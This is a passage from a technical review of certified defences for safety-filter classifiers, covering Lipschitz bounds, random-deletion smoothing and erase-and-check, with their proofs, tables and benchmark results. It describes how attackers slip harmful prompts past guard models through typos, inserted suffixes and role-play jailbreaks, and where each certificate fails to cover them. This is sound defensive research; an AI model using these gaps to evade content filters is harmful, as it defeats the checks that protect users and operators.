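Longer texts are easier to certify. The news items that LipsLev certified at one edit averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the rest. For film-review sentences, the averages were 127 and 98. Enumeration also found longer texts more stable, so a tighter bound does not fully explain the difference. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a single character changes the meaning of a long text less. The network's design probably contributes too, because it adds up evidence from every position. A long text can therefore build up a large margin, while the limit on one edit's effect is the same at any length. This would help certify long flagged messages but not short abusive ones.

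The team also trained networks with two, three and four convolutional layers, and both plain and certified accuracy fell as they added layers. They suspect that the divisions weaken the training signal as it passes back through the network, but they had no remedy.

### Why transformers are harder

LipsLev does not cover transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles: tokenizers, the poor record of transformers that read single characters, and standard attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Work up to late 2026 has made some progress on tokenizers and attention but has not produced a usable certificate.

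A bound in characters requires a limit on how many tokens one character edit can change. Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, gives such a limit for a common type of tokenizer, which starts from single symbols and joins neighbouring pieces according to a ranked list of merge rules. If no rule produces a piece used by a rule of equal or higher rank, one character edit changes the token sequence by at most (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 token edits, where m is the number of rules. The list used by GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, meets this condition. With its 50,000 rules, the limit is about 1.25 billion token edits, which is useless for the flagged message because it has at most a few hundred tokens. The limit has to hold for every list of that length, so GPT-2's true worst case may be far smaller. The analysis also leaves out GPT-2's first step, splitting the text into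 words, which should keep most changes local. However, in measurements from *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), character edits disturbed the tokens six to ten times as much as word edits did.

A transformer that reads single characters would avoid the tokenizer. The objection that such models classify poorly is the weakest of the three, because its evidence is a benchmark published in 2021, which measured the accuracy of models of that time and did not establish a mathematical limit.

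The products inside attention, which loosen interval bounds, also rule out a finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose a position with query q attends to two others, one whose key and value are both c and one whose key and value are both −c. Softmax then gives an output of c × tanh(qc), where tanh is an S-shaped function with slope 1 at zero. When q is near zero, a small change in q moves the output c² times as far. Since c can be as large as we like, no single constant covers all inputs.

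Real inputs are bounded, however, because a model has a finite list of token embeddings and its normalisation steps keep later values in range. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) confirms that attention has a finite constant when the inputs are bounded and the length is fixed. But Luo and colleagues note that the known bounds grow with text length and input size, and a character edit can change the length.

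Transformers can also be trained to have a small Lipschitz constant from the start. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed the normalisation steps, rescaled the attention scores and capped the weights throughout training. A tiny model trained on Shakespeare worked well with a constant below 2. At 145 million parameters, a model with a constant below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, the team had to relax the caps until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴.

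With a constant of that size, even a margin of 100 would certify only changes of about 10⁻²⁶² in the embeddings, far less than the gap between any two tokens. The true constant is probably much smaller. The largest value inside the model was 160 on a large batch of text, which suggests that the model operates far from the worst case the bound assumes. But a certificate has to use a proven constant. These bounds also apply to distances between vectors, so certifying against a number of edits would need a further step like the ERP distance.

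Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, limits attention differently. In standard attention, many positions can attend to the same one, which multiplies the effect of any change there. Pethick uses a variant in which the attention weights each position gives and those it receives both add up to 1. Together with normalised inputs and limits on the weight matrices, this gives a bound that does not grow with the length of the text. The method is meant to keep training stable. Its bound compares inputs of equal length, so it does not cover an inserted character.

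Model size alone no longer prevents Lipschitz certification, since *LipNeXt* (2026) extended it to image classifiers with a billion parameters, using an architecture without attention. But in October 2026 Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they judged Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification. An operator who wants this kind of certificate today would have to replace the guard model with a small convolutional classifier trained for the purpose, and accept its lower accuracy.

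## Deleting parts of the text at random and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing can certify a classifier of any size or design because it uses only the classifier's labels. The operator makes many copies of the message, deletes words at random from each, runs the classifier on every copy and takes the most frequent label. If someone has changed one or two words of the message, most copies no longer contain the changed words, so the change has little effect on the vote.

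Voting on the copies' labels creates a new classifier, which researchers call the smoothed classifier. The guard that labels the copies is the base classifier. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so an operator who runs the guard once on each incoming message has no guarantee.

SAFER, the voting method mentioned earlier, covers only synonym swaps. In RS-Del, Huang and colleagues showed that random deletion gives a certificate in edit distance. They built it to detect malware, so the input is a program file and the units are bytes. In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues extended the proof to more than two labels and tested it on ordinary text, with words as the units.

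### How far an edit can move the vote

The simplest case is two versions of the 70-word message that differ in a single replaced word. Suppose we make copies in pairs, deleting each word with probability p = 0.9 and always deleting the same positions from both versions. In nine pairs out of ten, the word that differs is deleted, so the two copies are identical and the guard gives them the same label. The share of copies labeled "harmful" can therefore differ by at most 0.1 between the two versions.

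If the two texts differ in r words, the copies in a pair are identical whenever all r positions are deleted, which happens with probability pʳ. Each label's share of the vote can therefore differ between the texts by at most 1 − pʳ.

Let s₁ be the share of the most frequent label and s₂ the share of the runner-up. At worst, the top label loses 1 − pʳ and the runner-up gains all of it. The result of the vote still holds if

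s₁ − (1 − pʳ) > s₂ + (1 − pʳ), which is the same as pʳ > (2 + s₂ − s₁)/2.

Solving for r gives the radius in CERT-ED:

r = floor( log_p( (2 + s₂ − s₁)/2 ) ).

Suppose 95% of the copies are classified as "harmful" and 5% as "safe". Then (2 + 0.05 − 0.95)/2 = 0.55, and the logarithm of 0.55 to base 0.9 is 5.67, so the certified radius is 5. We can check this directly. Since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59, replacing five words can change the shares by at most 41 percentage points, which leaves "harmful" with at least 54%. Replacing six could change them by 47 points, and "harmful" might drop to 48%, less than a majority.

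### Insertions and deletions

Copies made only by deleting words can also protect against insertions and substitutions. The random changes don't have to be the same kind as the attacker's, because the proof requires only that two texts a few edits apart produce many of the same copies. Deletion achieves this because it can remove a difference from whichever text contains it.

The general proof uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order. For "send the money now please" and "send money right now please", this is "send money now please". If we delete "the" from the first text and "right" from the second, the texts become identical, and they stay identical if we then delete the same words from both. Both texts can therefore produce all 16 selections of these four words.

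Suppose that the certified text x has n words, another text x′ has m words, and their longest common subsequence has L. The proof has three steps:

- A copy of x is certain to be shared with x′ if it has lost all n − L words outside the common subsequence. This happens with probability pⁿ⁻ᴸ. Even if all the other copies of x have the top label, the shared copies with that label must have a total probability of at least s₁ − (1 − pⁿ⁻ᴸ).
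- A shared copy that keeps k words requires n − k deletions from x and m − k from x′. It is therefore pᵐ⁻ⁿ times as likely to come from x′ as from x, whatever k is.
- The share of the top label at x′ is therefore at least pᵐ⁻ⁿ(s₁ − 1 + pⁿ⁻ᴸ).

A similar argument gives an upper limit for the runner-up's share. With one edit, p = 0.9 and s₁ = 0.95, the lower limit on the top share is 0.850 if x′ has one word replaced, 0.855 if it has one word more, and 0.944 if it has one word fewer. Substitutions lower the limit most because they leave each text with a word that doesn't match the other. Huang and colleagues show that r substitutions are also the worst mixture of r edits, so the formula for replaced words holds for any such mixture.

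An operator who is concerned about only some kinds of edit can get a larger radius. With the same shares of 95% and 5%, the certificate covers 6 edits if the sender could only insert and delete words, and 21 if the sender could only insert them. The radius is larger with insertions alone because the original is then a shortened version of the received message, so many of the random copies are also copies of the original, and the guard has already voted on them.

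### Estimating the shares

To find the exact shares for a 70-word message, the operator would have to consider all 2⁷⁰ (about 10²¹) ways of deleting words from it, so the operator draws a random sample instead. In the CERT-ED experiments, a first batch of 1,000 copies determines the label, and a second batch of 4,000 gives 95% confidence limits on the shares. If the two batches favour different labels, the radius is zero.

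If the guard labels 3,800 of the 4,000 copies "harmful", the lower limit for that share is about 94.3% and the upper limit for "safe" is about 5.7%. The radius is still 5. The guard must run thousands of times for each message.

The certificate applies to a vote over unlimited copies, so a vote over a finite number can still be wrong. In the example, an attacker's five edits could lower the true share of votes for "harmful" to 54%, and a vote over 1,000 copies would then give the wrong label about once in 200 tries. Using more copies makes this error rarer.

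The base classifier also needs training on randomly shortened texts, which both papers do, because a guard that has seen only complete sentences does badly on copies with most of their words missing. This is ordinary fine-tuning, and unlike the previous section's training for small Lipschitz constants, it works for a large transformer. The tokenizer isn't an obstacle either, because the deletion happens before the text reaches the model.

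### The ceiling

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. With s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0, the formula becomes log_p(1/2), the number of edits at which half the copies still contain none of the changed words.

| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | Left of 400 characters | Left of 70 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 80 | 14 |
| 90% | 6 | 40 | 7 |
| 95% | 13 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 68 | 4 | 0.7 |

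Only a proof that uses more information about the base classifier than its votes could raise this limit. Suppose a base classifier labels a copy "safe" if it contains any of seven particular words and "harmful" otherwise. If a message contains none of the seven, every copy of it is labeled "harmful". If the sender replaces seven of the message's words with these, about 52% of the copies contain at least one of them at a deletion rate of 90%, and the majority vote changes to "safe". A proof that uses only the votes can't rule out such a classifier, so it can't certify seven edits at this rate.

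The ceiling means a larger radius requires shorter copies. To certify r edits, each copy can keep at most about 0.69/r of the text.

This limit is severe if the units are characters. A certificate for six character edits needs a deletion rate of about 90%, which leaves 40 scattered characters of the 400. "The water is now safe to drink" would shrink to about three characters, such as *hsd*. A given five-letter word would survive intact in about one copy in 100,000. The guard would have to recognise a harmful request in most copies from fragments like these.

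Deleting words at the same rate leaves about seven whole words, which may include one that helps the classifier decide. An operator who wants protection from character edits can therefore do better by certifying against word edits and converting the result to a guarantee for character edits, although the conversion reduces the certified radius.

Malware files suit the method much better because they are so long. On one collection of Windows programs, RS-Del deleted 99.5% of the bytes and still classified 96.5% of the files correctly, compared with 98.9% for the same network without smoothing. It correctly classified and certified 91% of the files at 128 bytes. The median radius was 137 bytes, one below the ceiling of 138 and about 0.06% of a typical file, which would have around 250,000 bytes. Deleting 99.5% of a file that size leaves more than 1,000 bytes, but would leave only two characters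 of the 400-character message.

The ceilings in the table assume a majority vote, but RS-Del's thresholds are adjustable. An operator could flag a message whenever at least 20% of the copies are classified as harmful. At a deletion rate of 90%, this raises the radius of a message with 95% of the votes for "harmful" from 5 to 13, but a message with 95% of the votes for "safe" then has a radius of only 1. In the malware experiments, lower thresholds raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy.

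### Results on ordinary text

The CERT-ED experiments used RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer related to BERT, on five tasks: the news topics (AG-News) and film reviews (IMDB) from earlier sections, spam detection (Spam-assassin), unreliable news (LUN) and satirical news (SatNews). The table gives the median certified radius in word edits, then the percentage of test texts the vote classified correctly. The first row is for the ordinary model without deletion.

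| Deletion rate (ceiling) | AG-News, 38 words on average | IMDB, 231 words | Spam-assassin, 228 words | LUN, 270 words | SatNews, 385 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – (94.8) | – (93.5) | – (98.0) | – (99.2) | – (94.2) |
| 80% (3) | 2 (93.3) | 1 (89.6) | 3 (97.8) | 3 (98.9) | 2 (95.6) |
| 90% (6) | 3 (91.7) | 2 (88.3) | 6 (97.8) | 6 (98.3) | 5 (93.2) |
| 95% (13) | 3 (87.8) | 3 (85.6) | 10 (97.8) | 10 (96.1) | 8 (92.1) |
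| 99% (68) | 0 (25.1) | 6 (68.0) | 25 (84.2) | 19 (86.9) | 16 (85.8) |

Huang and colleagues pick one deletion rate for each task as the best compromise: 80% for AG-News, 95% for SatNews and 90% for the other tasks. At those rates, smoothing lowers accuracy by 0.2 points (spam) to 5.2 points (film reviews), and the median radii range from 2 to 8 words.

The median radius of 6 for spam and LUN is the largest that the deletion rate allows, so a better base classifier could not raise it. Only a higher deletion rate could. A rate of 95% raises both medians without reducing accuracy for spam, but lowers accuracy for LUN by about two points. The other three medians are below their maximums. For film reviews, the median is 2 although 6 was possible, because the classifier's labels for the copies vary too much.

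This difference probably arises because the evidence is spread more evenly through the text in some tasks than in others. A spam email looks like spam throughout, so a random tenth of it is usually enough to identify it. Whether a film review is positive may depend on one adjective or a "not", which most copies lose. None of the five tasks involves harmful prompts, so it is unclear which pattern they would follow. A message that is abusive throughout would presumably behave like spam. A long, harmless message with one dangerous request would be harder to classify than a film review, since deleting 90% of the text would remove the words that matter from most copies.

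Text length also matters. At a deletion rate of 90%, a 38-word news item keeps fewer than four words on average. At 99%, most copies are empty or nearly empty, and accuracy on the four news topics falls to 25%, the same as guessing. The spam emails closest in length to the 70-word message are the shortest quarter, which average 74 words. At a deletion rate of 90%, the vote classified 97.7% of these correctly, and the median certificate covered about 10³¹ texts, the number one would expect for five word edits.

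These results are much stronger than those of the Lipschitz method, which certified 38.8% of news items against one character edit. With CERT-ED, at least half of the items have a radius of two words, which is enough to cover any single character edit. However, CERT-ED's certificates hold only with 95% confidence, and computing them requires running the model many times.

### Masking words instead of deleting them

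Before CERT-ED, the main smoothing method for arbitrary word changes was RanMASK (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which replaces random words with a blank marker instead of removing them. The idea is the same: if most words are hidden, few copies show all of the attacker's changes, and those that show only some of them are less likely to mislead the model. *RobustMask* (2025) extended this method to systems that rank search results.

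But masking keeps the length of the text, so a masked copy of a 70-word message can never match a masked copy of a 71-word message. The proof therefore fails if someone inserts a word. RanMASK certifies only substitutions, and its radius is a Hamming distance.

Huang and colleagues compare such a radius with one in edit distance by counting the texts that each certificate covers, a number they call its certified cardinality. They assume a vocabulary of 50,265 words. For a 70-word message, a Hamming certificate of radius 1 covers about 3.5 million substitutions. An edit distance certificate of radius 1 covers those plus about 3.5 million insertions and 70 deletions, or about twice as many texts. The count is exact for RanMASK, but for edit distance they use a lower bound that is usually about ten times too small.

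CERT-ED did better than RanMASK on four of the five tasks, both by this measure and in accuracy. On satirical news, its certificates covered up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK's at the same certified accuracy. That factor corresponds to only between one and two more word edits, because each additional edit multiplies the count by roughly ten million.

The exception was AG-News, the task with the shortest texts. At a rate of 90%, RanMASK had a median radius of 4 and an accuracy of 92.4%, while CERT-ED had 3 and 91.7%. Blanks preserve the text's length and the positions of the remaining words, which may help when few words are left. On longer texts, the many blanks seem to reduce the model's accuracy. With 95% of the words masked, accuracy on film reviews fell to 50%, the same as random guessing.

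*MaskPure* (2024) gives somewhat larger radii for RanMASK on AG-News, including a median of 1 with only 40% of the words masked. That median can't be proven in the sense described here, because a changed word is visible in 60% of the copies, which is enough to flip the vote if the model misclassifies all of them. The figures depend on an approximation of how the model votes, so they are better read as estimates.

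### Certifying distances between embeddings

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, also set out to cover insertions and deletions. They treat every change to a text as a combination of moving words to new positions and changing their embeddings. Their certificate holds as long as both changes stay within certain limits. They use a different kind of random noise for each of four attacks: swapping synonyms, reordering words, inserting them and deleting them. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% against five published attacks.

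These certificates don't translate into a number of edits. Text-CRS measures reordering by adding up how many places each word moves. If someone deletes the first word of a 70-word text, the other 69 words each move one place forward, and the deleted word, now a blank, moves 69 places to the end, for a total of 138. But even if the vote is unanimous, the method can certify a total of at most 70, the length of the text.

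For a text of n words, the total is 2(n − 1), which exceeds n when n is greater than 2. In their CERT-ED paper, Huang and colleagues conclude that Text-CRS certifies no edit distance for texts of more than two words, and they left it out of their experiments. Their calculation assumes the worst case, a text that fills the model's fixed input length. A much shorter text, padded with blanks, could tolerate a deletion. Insertions fail for another reason: the certified change in the embeddings is smaller than the gap between the two most distant words in the vocabulary, so the certificate doesn't cover an arbitrary new word.

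Text-CRS may still protect against the attacks it was designed for, which replace words with synonyms or move them a short distance. But it can't guarantee that inserting or deleting a single word won't change the classifier's output.

### Under attack

Huang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed models directly, using five published attack programs on 1,000 texts from each task. The programs could make more edits than the certificates covered, so these tests measure something different from the certified radius. The table shows results for two of the programs, DeepWordBug, which makes typos inside words, and BAE-I, which inserts new words. Each figure is the percentage of texts that the model still classified correctly after the attack when smoothing masked or deleted 90% of the words.

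| | DeepWordBug: ordinary model | DeepWordBug: RanMASK | DeepWordBug: CERT-ED | BAE-I: ordinary model | BAE-I: RanMASK | BAE-I: CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 43.5 | 47.7 | 56.9 | 58.5 | 79.6 | 78.1 |
| IMDB | 30.0 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 28.1 | 81.9 | 71.1 |
| Spam-assassin | 80.2 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 94.9 |
| LUN | 78.5 | 90.5 | 93.3 | 80.1 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| SatNews | 61.4 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 | 91.7 |

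Both smoothed models resisted attacks better than the ordinary one. CERT-ED beat RanMASK on every task against typos and against the two attacks that swap words. It beat RanMASK against the two attacks that insert words, BAE-I and Clare, only on the two tasks with the longest texts. This is surprising because RanMASK has no certificate against insertions.

Huang and colleagues attribute it to speed. Each attack had ten minutes per text, and they counted an attack that ran out of time as a failure. CERT-ED runs about three times as fast as RanMASK because its copies are shorter, so the attacker gets more attempts. On AG-News, Clare averaged 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK. On SatNews, every Clare attack ran out of time against both. The explanation is plausible, but it also means the good scores against insertions partly reflect the time limit, and an attacker with more time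 would do better against either method.

The film review results show that a small certified radius can give little protection in practice. CERT-ED classified 87.9% of the sampled reviews correctly before DeepWordBug added typos and 49.9% afterwards. The certificates, which had a median radius of two words, remained valid because DeepWordBug changed more words than they covered.

### A deletion rate that depends on length

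A fixed deletion rate suits texts of average length and wastes potential on long ones. A rate of 90% leaves 100 words of a 1,000-word email, far more than a spam filter needs, and limits the radius to 6. *AdaptDel*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, raises the rate for longer texts so that each copy keeps about the same number of words. For a text of n words, the version in the main experiments uses

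deletion rate = the larger of 0.9 and 1 − k/n,

where k is about a tenth of the average length in the data. For spam, k is 23. The 1,000-word email then loses 97.7% of its words, and at a fixed rate of 97.7% the ceiling would be 29 edits. The 70-word message still loses 90%, so it gains nothing.

The change breaks a step in the earlier proof. With a fixed rate, every shared copy is pᵐ⁻ⁿ times as likely to come from one text as from the other, however many words it keeps. If the rate depends on length, inserting a word raises it slightly, so short copies become more common and long ones rarer.

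Suppose k is 10 and the sender inserts a word into a 100-word text, which raises the deletion rate from 90% to 90.1%. Among the copies that lose the inserted word, an empty copy becomes about 12% more likely, one that keeps ten words stays about as likely as before, and one that keeps twenty becomes about 10% less likely. The effect on the vote now depends on which copies the guard labels "harmful", and we can't tell this from the share of "harmful" votes alone.

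The proof starts from a lower bound on the total probability that the shared "harmful" copies have in the certified text. It must then assume the worst case, in which these copies have the smallest total probability in the edited text that this bound allows. Finding that smallest total is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items by weight and value. Each copy is an item, its weight is its probability in the certified text, and its value is its probability in the edited text.

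Knapsack problems are hard in general, but this one is simpler because all copies that keep the same number of words have the same weight and value, so the proof can handle them as a group. After an insertion, it fills the knapsack with the longest copies first, because their probability falls the most, and continues with shorter ones until it reaches the required total. After a deletion, it starts with the shortest copies instead. It rounds the last group down, which makes the bound slightly looser but keeps it valid.

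The bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence. The method can therefore check each combination of insertion, deletion and substitution counts once, instead of checking every edited text. In the experiments, these checks took less than 5% of the running time, and collecting the model's votes took the rest.

A second version, AdaptDel+, divides texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. The next table compares both versions with CERT-ED at a fixed deletion rate of 90%. Each cell gives the mean certified radius in words, followed by the accuracy in percent. Yelp is a set of customer reviews rated from one to five stars.

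| | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.75 (58.6) | 0.99 (57.0) | 0.77 (56.2) |
| IMDB | 2.35 (88.3) | 2.86 (88.0) | 2.77 (88.1) |
| Spam-assassin | 5.03 (97.8) | 6.25 (97.7) | 12.35 (96.9) |
| LUN | 4.94 (98.2) | 5.65 (97.9) | 10.69 (95.1) |

AdaptDel raises the mean radius by 14% to 32% and lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 points. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the mean radius for spam and LUN but adds little on the two review tasks, where deletion removes evidence the classifier needs. On Yelp, even the ordinary model is right only 69.3% of the time, and more than half of the texts have no certificate with any of the three methods.

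The paper's headline result, that the median certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts, is for spam, where the count rises from about 10³⁹ to 10⁷³, or roughly five more word edits. Most of this gain doesn't come from adapting the deletion rate to text length, because CERT-ED with a fixed rate of 95% already reaches 10⁶⁷ on the same emails. Its accuracy is 97.8%, almost a percentage point higher than AdaptDel+. With its minimum rate also set to 95%, AdaptDel reaches 10⁷⁰. On LUN, the same comparison gives 10⁶¹ for the fixed rate and 10⁶⁶ for AdaptDel, at nearly equal accuracy. When both methods delete about as much, adapting the rate adds less than one edit to the certificate for the median text, although the longest texts gain more.

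The larger certificates also didn't make the model harder to fool in practice. The AdaptDel paper reports that AdaptDel and CERT-ED did about equally well against the same five attack programs, run on 200 texts per task. Both still classified 54% of film reviews correctly after DeepWordBug added typos.

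## Guaranteeing only that harmful text stays flagged

The certificates in the previous sections protect a text's label whether the text is harmful or safe. A safety filter often needs this guarantee only for harmful texts, since attackers rarely want safe text blocked. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, describe the same asymmetry in spam filtering, malware detection, hate speech removal and fraud detection, and define a certificate that covers only the class attackers try to escape.

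Some attackers instead want harmless text to be flagged. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that exploit a guard's false alarms to block other people's legitimate requests, either by putting adversarial text in the prompt or by poisoning the model's fine-tuning.

A proof can be much simpler if it guarantees nothing about safe texts. Pfrommer and colleagues build networks whose score for the sensitive class is a convex function, so its graph never drops below any of its tangents. The slope at one input therefore limits how fast the score can fall in any direction, and dividing the score by the slope gives a certified radius in a single calculation. Nothing limits how fast the score can rise, so the other class gets no certificate. The method needs inputs of fixed length, so it can't cover an inserted character.

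### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues published a one-sided method for prompts in 2023 and presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024. Their procedure, erase-and-check, makes shortened copies of the received prompt by removing up to d tokens in every permitted way. It then runs an ordinary safety filter on the prompt and all the copies, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

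To prove the guarantee, suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and a sender adds at most d tokens to it in a permitted way. One of the shortened copies of the altered prompt is then P itself, which the filter flags, so the procedure flags the altered prompt.

In the paper's worked example, the sender puts six nonsense words after a harmful request. With d = 10, the procedure makes ten copies by cutting words from the end, and the sixth copy is the original request.

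The proof depends only on whether the filter flags P, so it holds for any model. It also lets us measure certified accuracy without running any attacks. If the filter flags 92% of a set of unaltered harmful prompts, the procedure flags every permitted alteration of the prompts in that 92%, so the certified accuracy is 92% for every d. If the filter's output is partly random, the procedure is at least as likely to flag the altered prompt as the filter is to flag the original.

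The operator sees only the received message, so for them, passing it amounts to certifying its "safe" label by enumeration, and only against deletions. The procedure flags every message that fails this test.

### How many copies to check

The number of copies depends on where the sender may put the added text. Kumar and colleagues consider a suffix to the prompt, one or more blocks inserted anywhere, and single tokens scattered through the text. The table applies their procedure at the character level to a received message of length n = 400, with d = 20.

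| Where the added characters may be | Growth in the number of checks | Checks for d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | nd | 7,811 |
| In k blocks anywhere, each up to d long | (nd)ᵏ | about 29 million for two blocks |
| Scattered | nᵈ | about 3 × 10³³ |

For scattered characters, only very small values of d are practical. With d = 2, the guard checks the message itself, 400 copies with one character missing and 400 × 399/2 = 79,800 copies with two missing, or 80,201 texts in total. With d = 3, the total is 10,667,001. At 1,000 texts a second, the guard would need 80 seconds for d = 2 and almost three hours for d = 3. Erasing still requires far fewer checks than trying every edit, which meant about three billion texts at radius 2, because the number of erased copies doesn't depend on how many symbols the sender can type.

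Counting in characters also closes a gap in the token version, whose proof works only if the added tokens stay separate from the original ones. If a sender adds an *s* to *bomb*, the tokenizer may read *bombs* as a single token, and erasing it removes the original word as well. Kumar and colleagues deal with added text that splits a token, but not with text that merges with one.

### What erasing can't undo

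Erase-and-check covers only additions. If the sender deletes a character, erasing others can't restore it. If the sender changes *bomb* to *b0mb*, erasing the zero leaves *bmb*. The filter may well flag *bmb* too, but the proof no longer applies because none of the erased copies matches the original.

The operator could extend the procedure to one edit of any kind by checking all of the roughly 79,700 texts within one edit of the message. But this would flag many safe messages, because they are one edit away from a harmful one. For example, changing one letter in "How do I make a comb?" turns it into a question about bombs.

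Erasing alone forces some false alarms. Removing "bath" from "How do I make a bath bomb?" or "shelter" from "How do I make a bomb shelter?" leaves "How do I make a bomb?" If the filter flags that question, as it should, the procedure has to flag both longer questions too, since a sender could have produced either by adding one word. A better filter can't prevent these false alarms, because they follow from the guarantee.

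Ordinary filter errors add more false alarms, since every extra copy is another chance to flag a safe message. Suppose the filter wrongly flags one copy in a thousand, independently each time. It would flag about 2% of safe messages when checking the 21 copies for a suffix, and nearly all of them when checking the 7,811 copies for a single block. In practice, copies of the same message are very similar, so their errors are not independent. The true rates should therefore be lower, and they have to be measured.

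### Test results

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. One was Llama 2, a general chat model from Meta. They told it to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", and to choose "not harmful" if a request was unclear or incomplete. The other was DistilBERT, a small pretrained model that they fine-tuned for the task. Its training data included shortened copies of safe prompts, labelled safe.

Llama 2 flagged 92% of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a public collection, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 that were held out of its training. These rates are also the certified accuracies, whichever kind of insertion the operator chooses to cover. When set to cover suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

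Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster when the guarantee covered insertions anywhere in the prompt, and the team tested it only up to blocks of 12 tokens and three scattered tokens. DistilBERT passed 98.3% of safe prompts with blocks of up to 30 tokens and 99.2% with up to six scattered tokens, though the scattered case took 28 seconds per prompt.

These tests were fairly easy. The harmful prompts were blunt requests, and the safe ones were general-knowledge questions from ChatGPT on subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie. DistilBERT's false alarm rates were measured on 120 safe prompts, so 98.3% means it wrongly flagged two of them. Its true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

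The prompts were also very short, averaging about 15 tokens and never exceeding 33. Few had more than 20 tokens, which probably explains why checking blocks of up to 30 tokens took no longer than checking blocks of up to 20. Longer prompts would take much more time. For example, covering six scattered tokens in a 100-token message would need about 1.27 billion checks.

*JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark of attacks on chatbots, tested erase-and-check with Llama Guard as the filter and an erase length of 20. It judged erase-and-check the most solid of the three defences in its main comparison and found no large increase in refusals of harmless requests. The strongest attack, which combines a handwritten template with a random search, succeeded on 78% to 93% of harmful requests against four undefended chatbots, and on 8% to 25% with erase-and-check. The benchmark reused prompts found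 against the undefended chatbots, so an attacker who prepared for erase-and-check might do better.

These successes don't contradict the certificate, because the template adds far more than 20 tokens. Another attack, which adds only a suffix, still succeeded on 17% of requests to one chatbot. The filter, Llama Guard, probably failed to flag those requests even without the suffix, and the guarantee covers only requests that it flags without one.

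A later audit, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), found that erase-and-check had almost no benefit against fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-play scenarios. Across 100 of these prompts and six open-weight models, the attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time without a defence and 13.16% with erase-and-check, whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The harmful meaning runs through the whole of such prompts, so there is no short addition to erase and the certificate doesn't cover them.

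However, the audit may not have tested the published procedure. It counts 91 attacks as successful even though every shortened copy was judged unsafe. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, one unsafe verdict is enough to block the prompt. Blocking those 91 would have lowered the attack success rate to about 8%.

### Flagging on a share of the copies

Kumar and colleagues also compare their rule with a majority vote over the same copies. If a sender adds a suffix of a tokens, a of the d + 1 texts that the filter checks still contain some of it, and in the worst case the filter labels all of these safe. Most of the texts can then still be labelled harmful only if a is at most d/2, so with d = 20 the vote covers at most 10 tokens, while erase-and-check covers 20. The vote also works only if the filter labels most of the shortened copies harmful, which is difficult when the prompt has only 15 tokens.

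An operator can require any share of the copies to be flagged, from a single copy up to a majority. One of the team's faster variants suggests that less than a majority could work. It checks a random 30% of the shortened copies and has no certificate, but it caught more than 90% of prompts with adversarial suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The original prompt would be among the checked copies only about 30% of the time, so the filter must often have flagged other copies too.

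For randomly shortened copies, a one-sided certificate follows from the bound in the previous section. Let the score s be the share of a text's copies that the guard flags, where each copy loses each word with probability p. The operator flags the text if s is at least t. Replacing r words lowers the score by at most 1 − pʳ, and no other mixture of r edits lowers the bound further. The text therefore stays flagged if

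s − (1 − pʳ) ≥ t, which is the same as pʳ ≥ 1 + t − s.

The certified radius is

r = floor( log_p(1 + t − s) ).

With p = 0.9, t = 0.05 and s = 0.95, the logarithm of 0.10 to base 0.9 is 21.85, so the radius is 21 words. Under a majority vote, t is 0.5 and the radius is 5 words. The next table gives the radius for other thresholds and scores at the same deletion rate. The last column gives the number of edits for which a safe message is certain to stay unflagged if 2% of its copies are wrongly flagged.

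| Threshold t | Harmful, s = 1 | Harmful, s = 0.95 | Harmful, s = 0.70 | Safe, s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 20% | 15 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| 5% | 28 | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| 1% | 43 | 26 | 11 | already flagged |

A character edit changes at most two words, so a radius of 21 words covers any ten character edits, including substitutions and deletions. A majority vote with the same score covers only two edits. Erase-and-check would need more than ten million runs of the guard to cover three scattered insertions. Its guarantee is certain, though, while the 21-word guarantee is statistical.

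A vote over a limited number of copies is less reliable at a low threshold. After 21 edits, the true score could be as low as 5.9%, barely above the threshold. A vote over 1,000 copies would then miss the message about 9% of the time, while a vote over 10,000 copies would almost never miss it.

If the sender can only add words, a simpler argument gives a larger radius. A random copy of the altered message loses all r added words with probability pʳ. The remaining text is then a random copy of the original, which the guard flags with probability s. The altered message therefore scores at least s × pʳ, and in the example it stays flagged after 27 added words.

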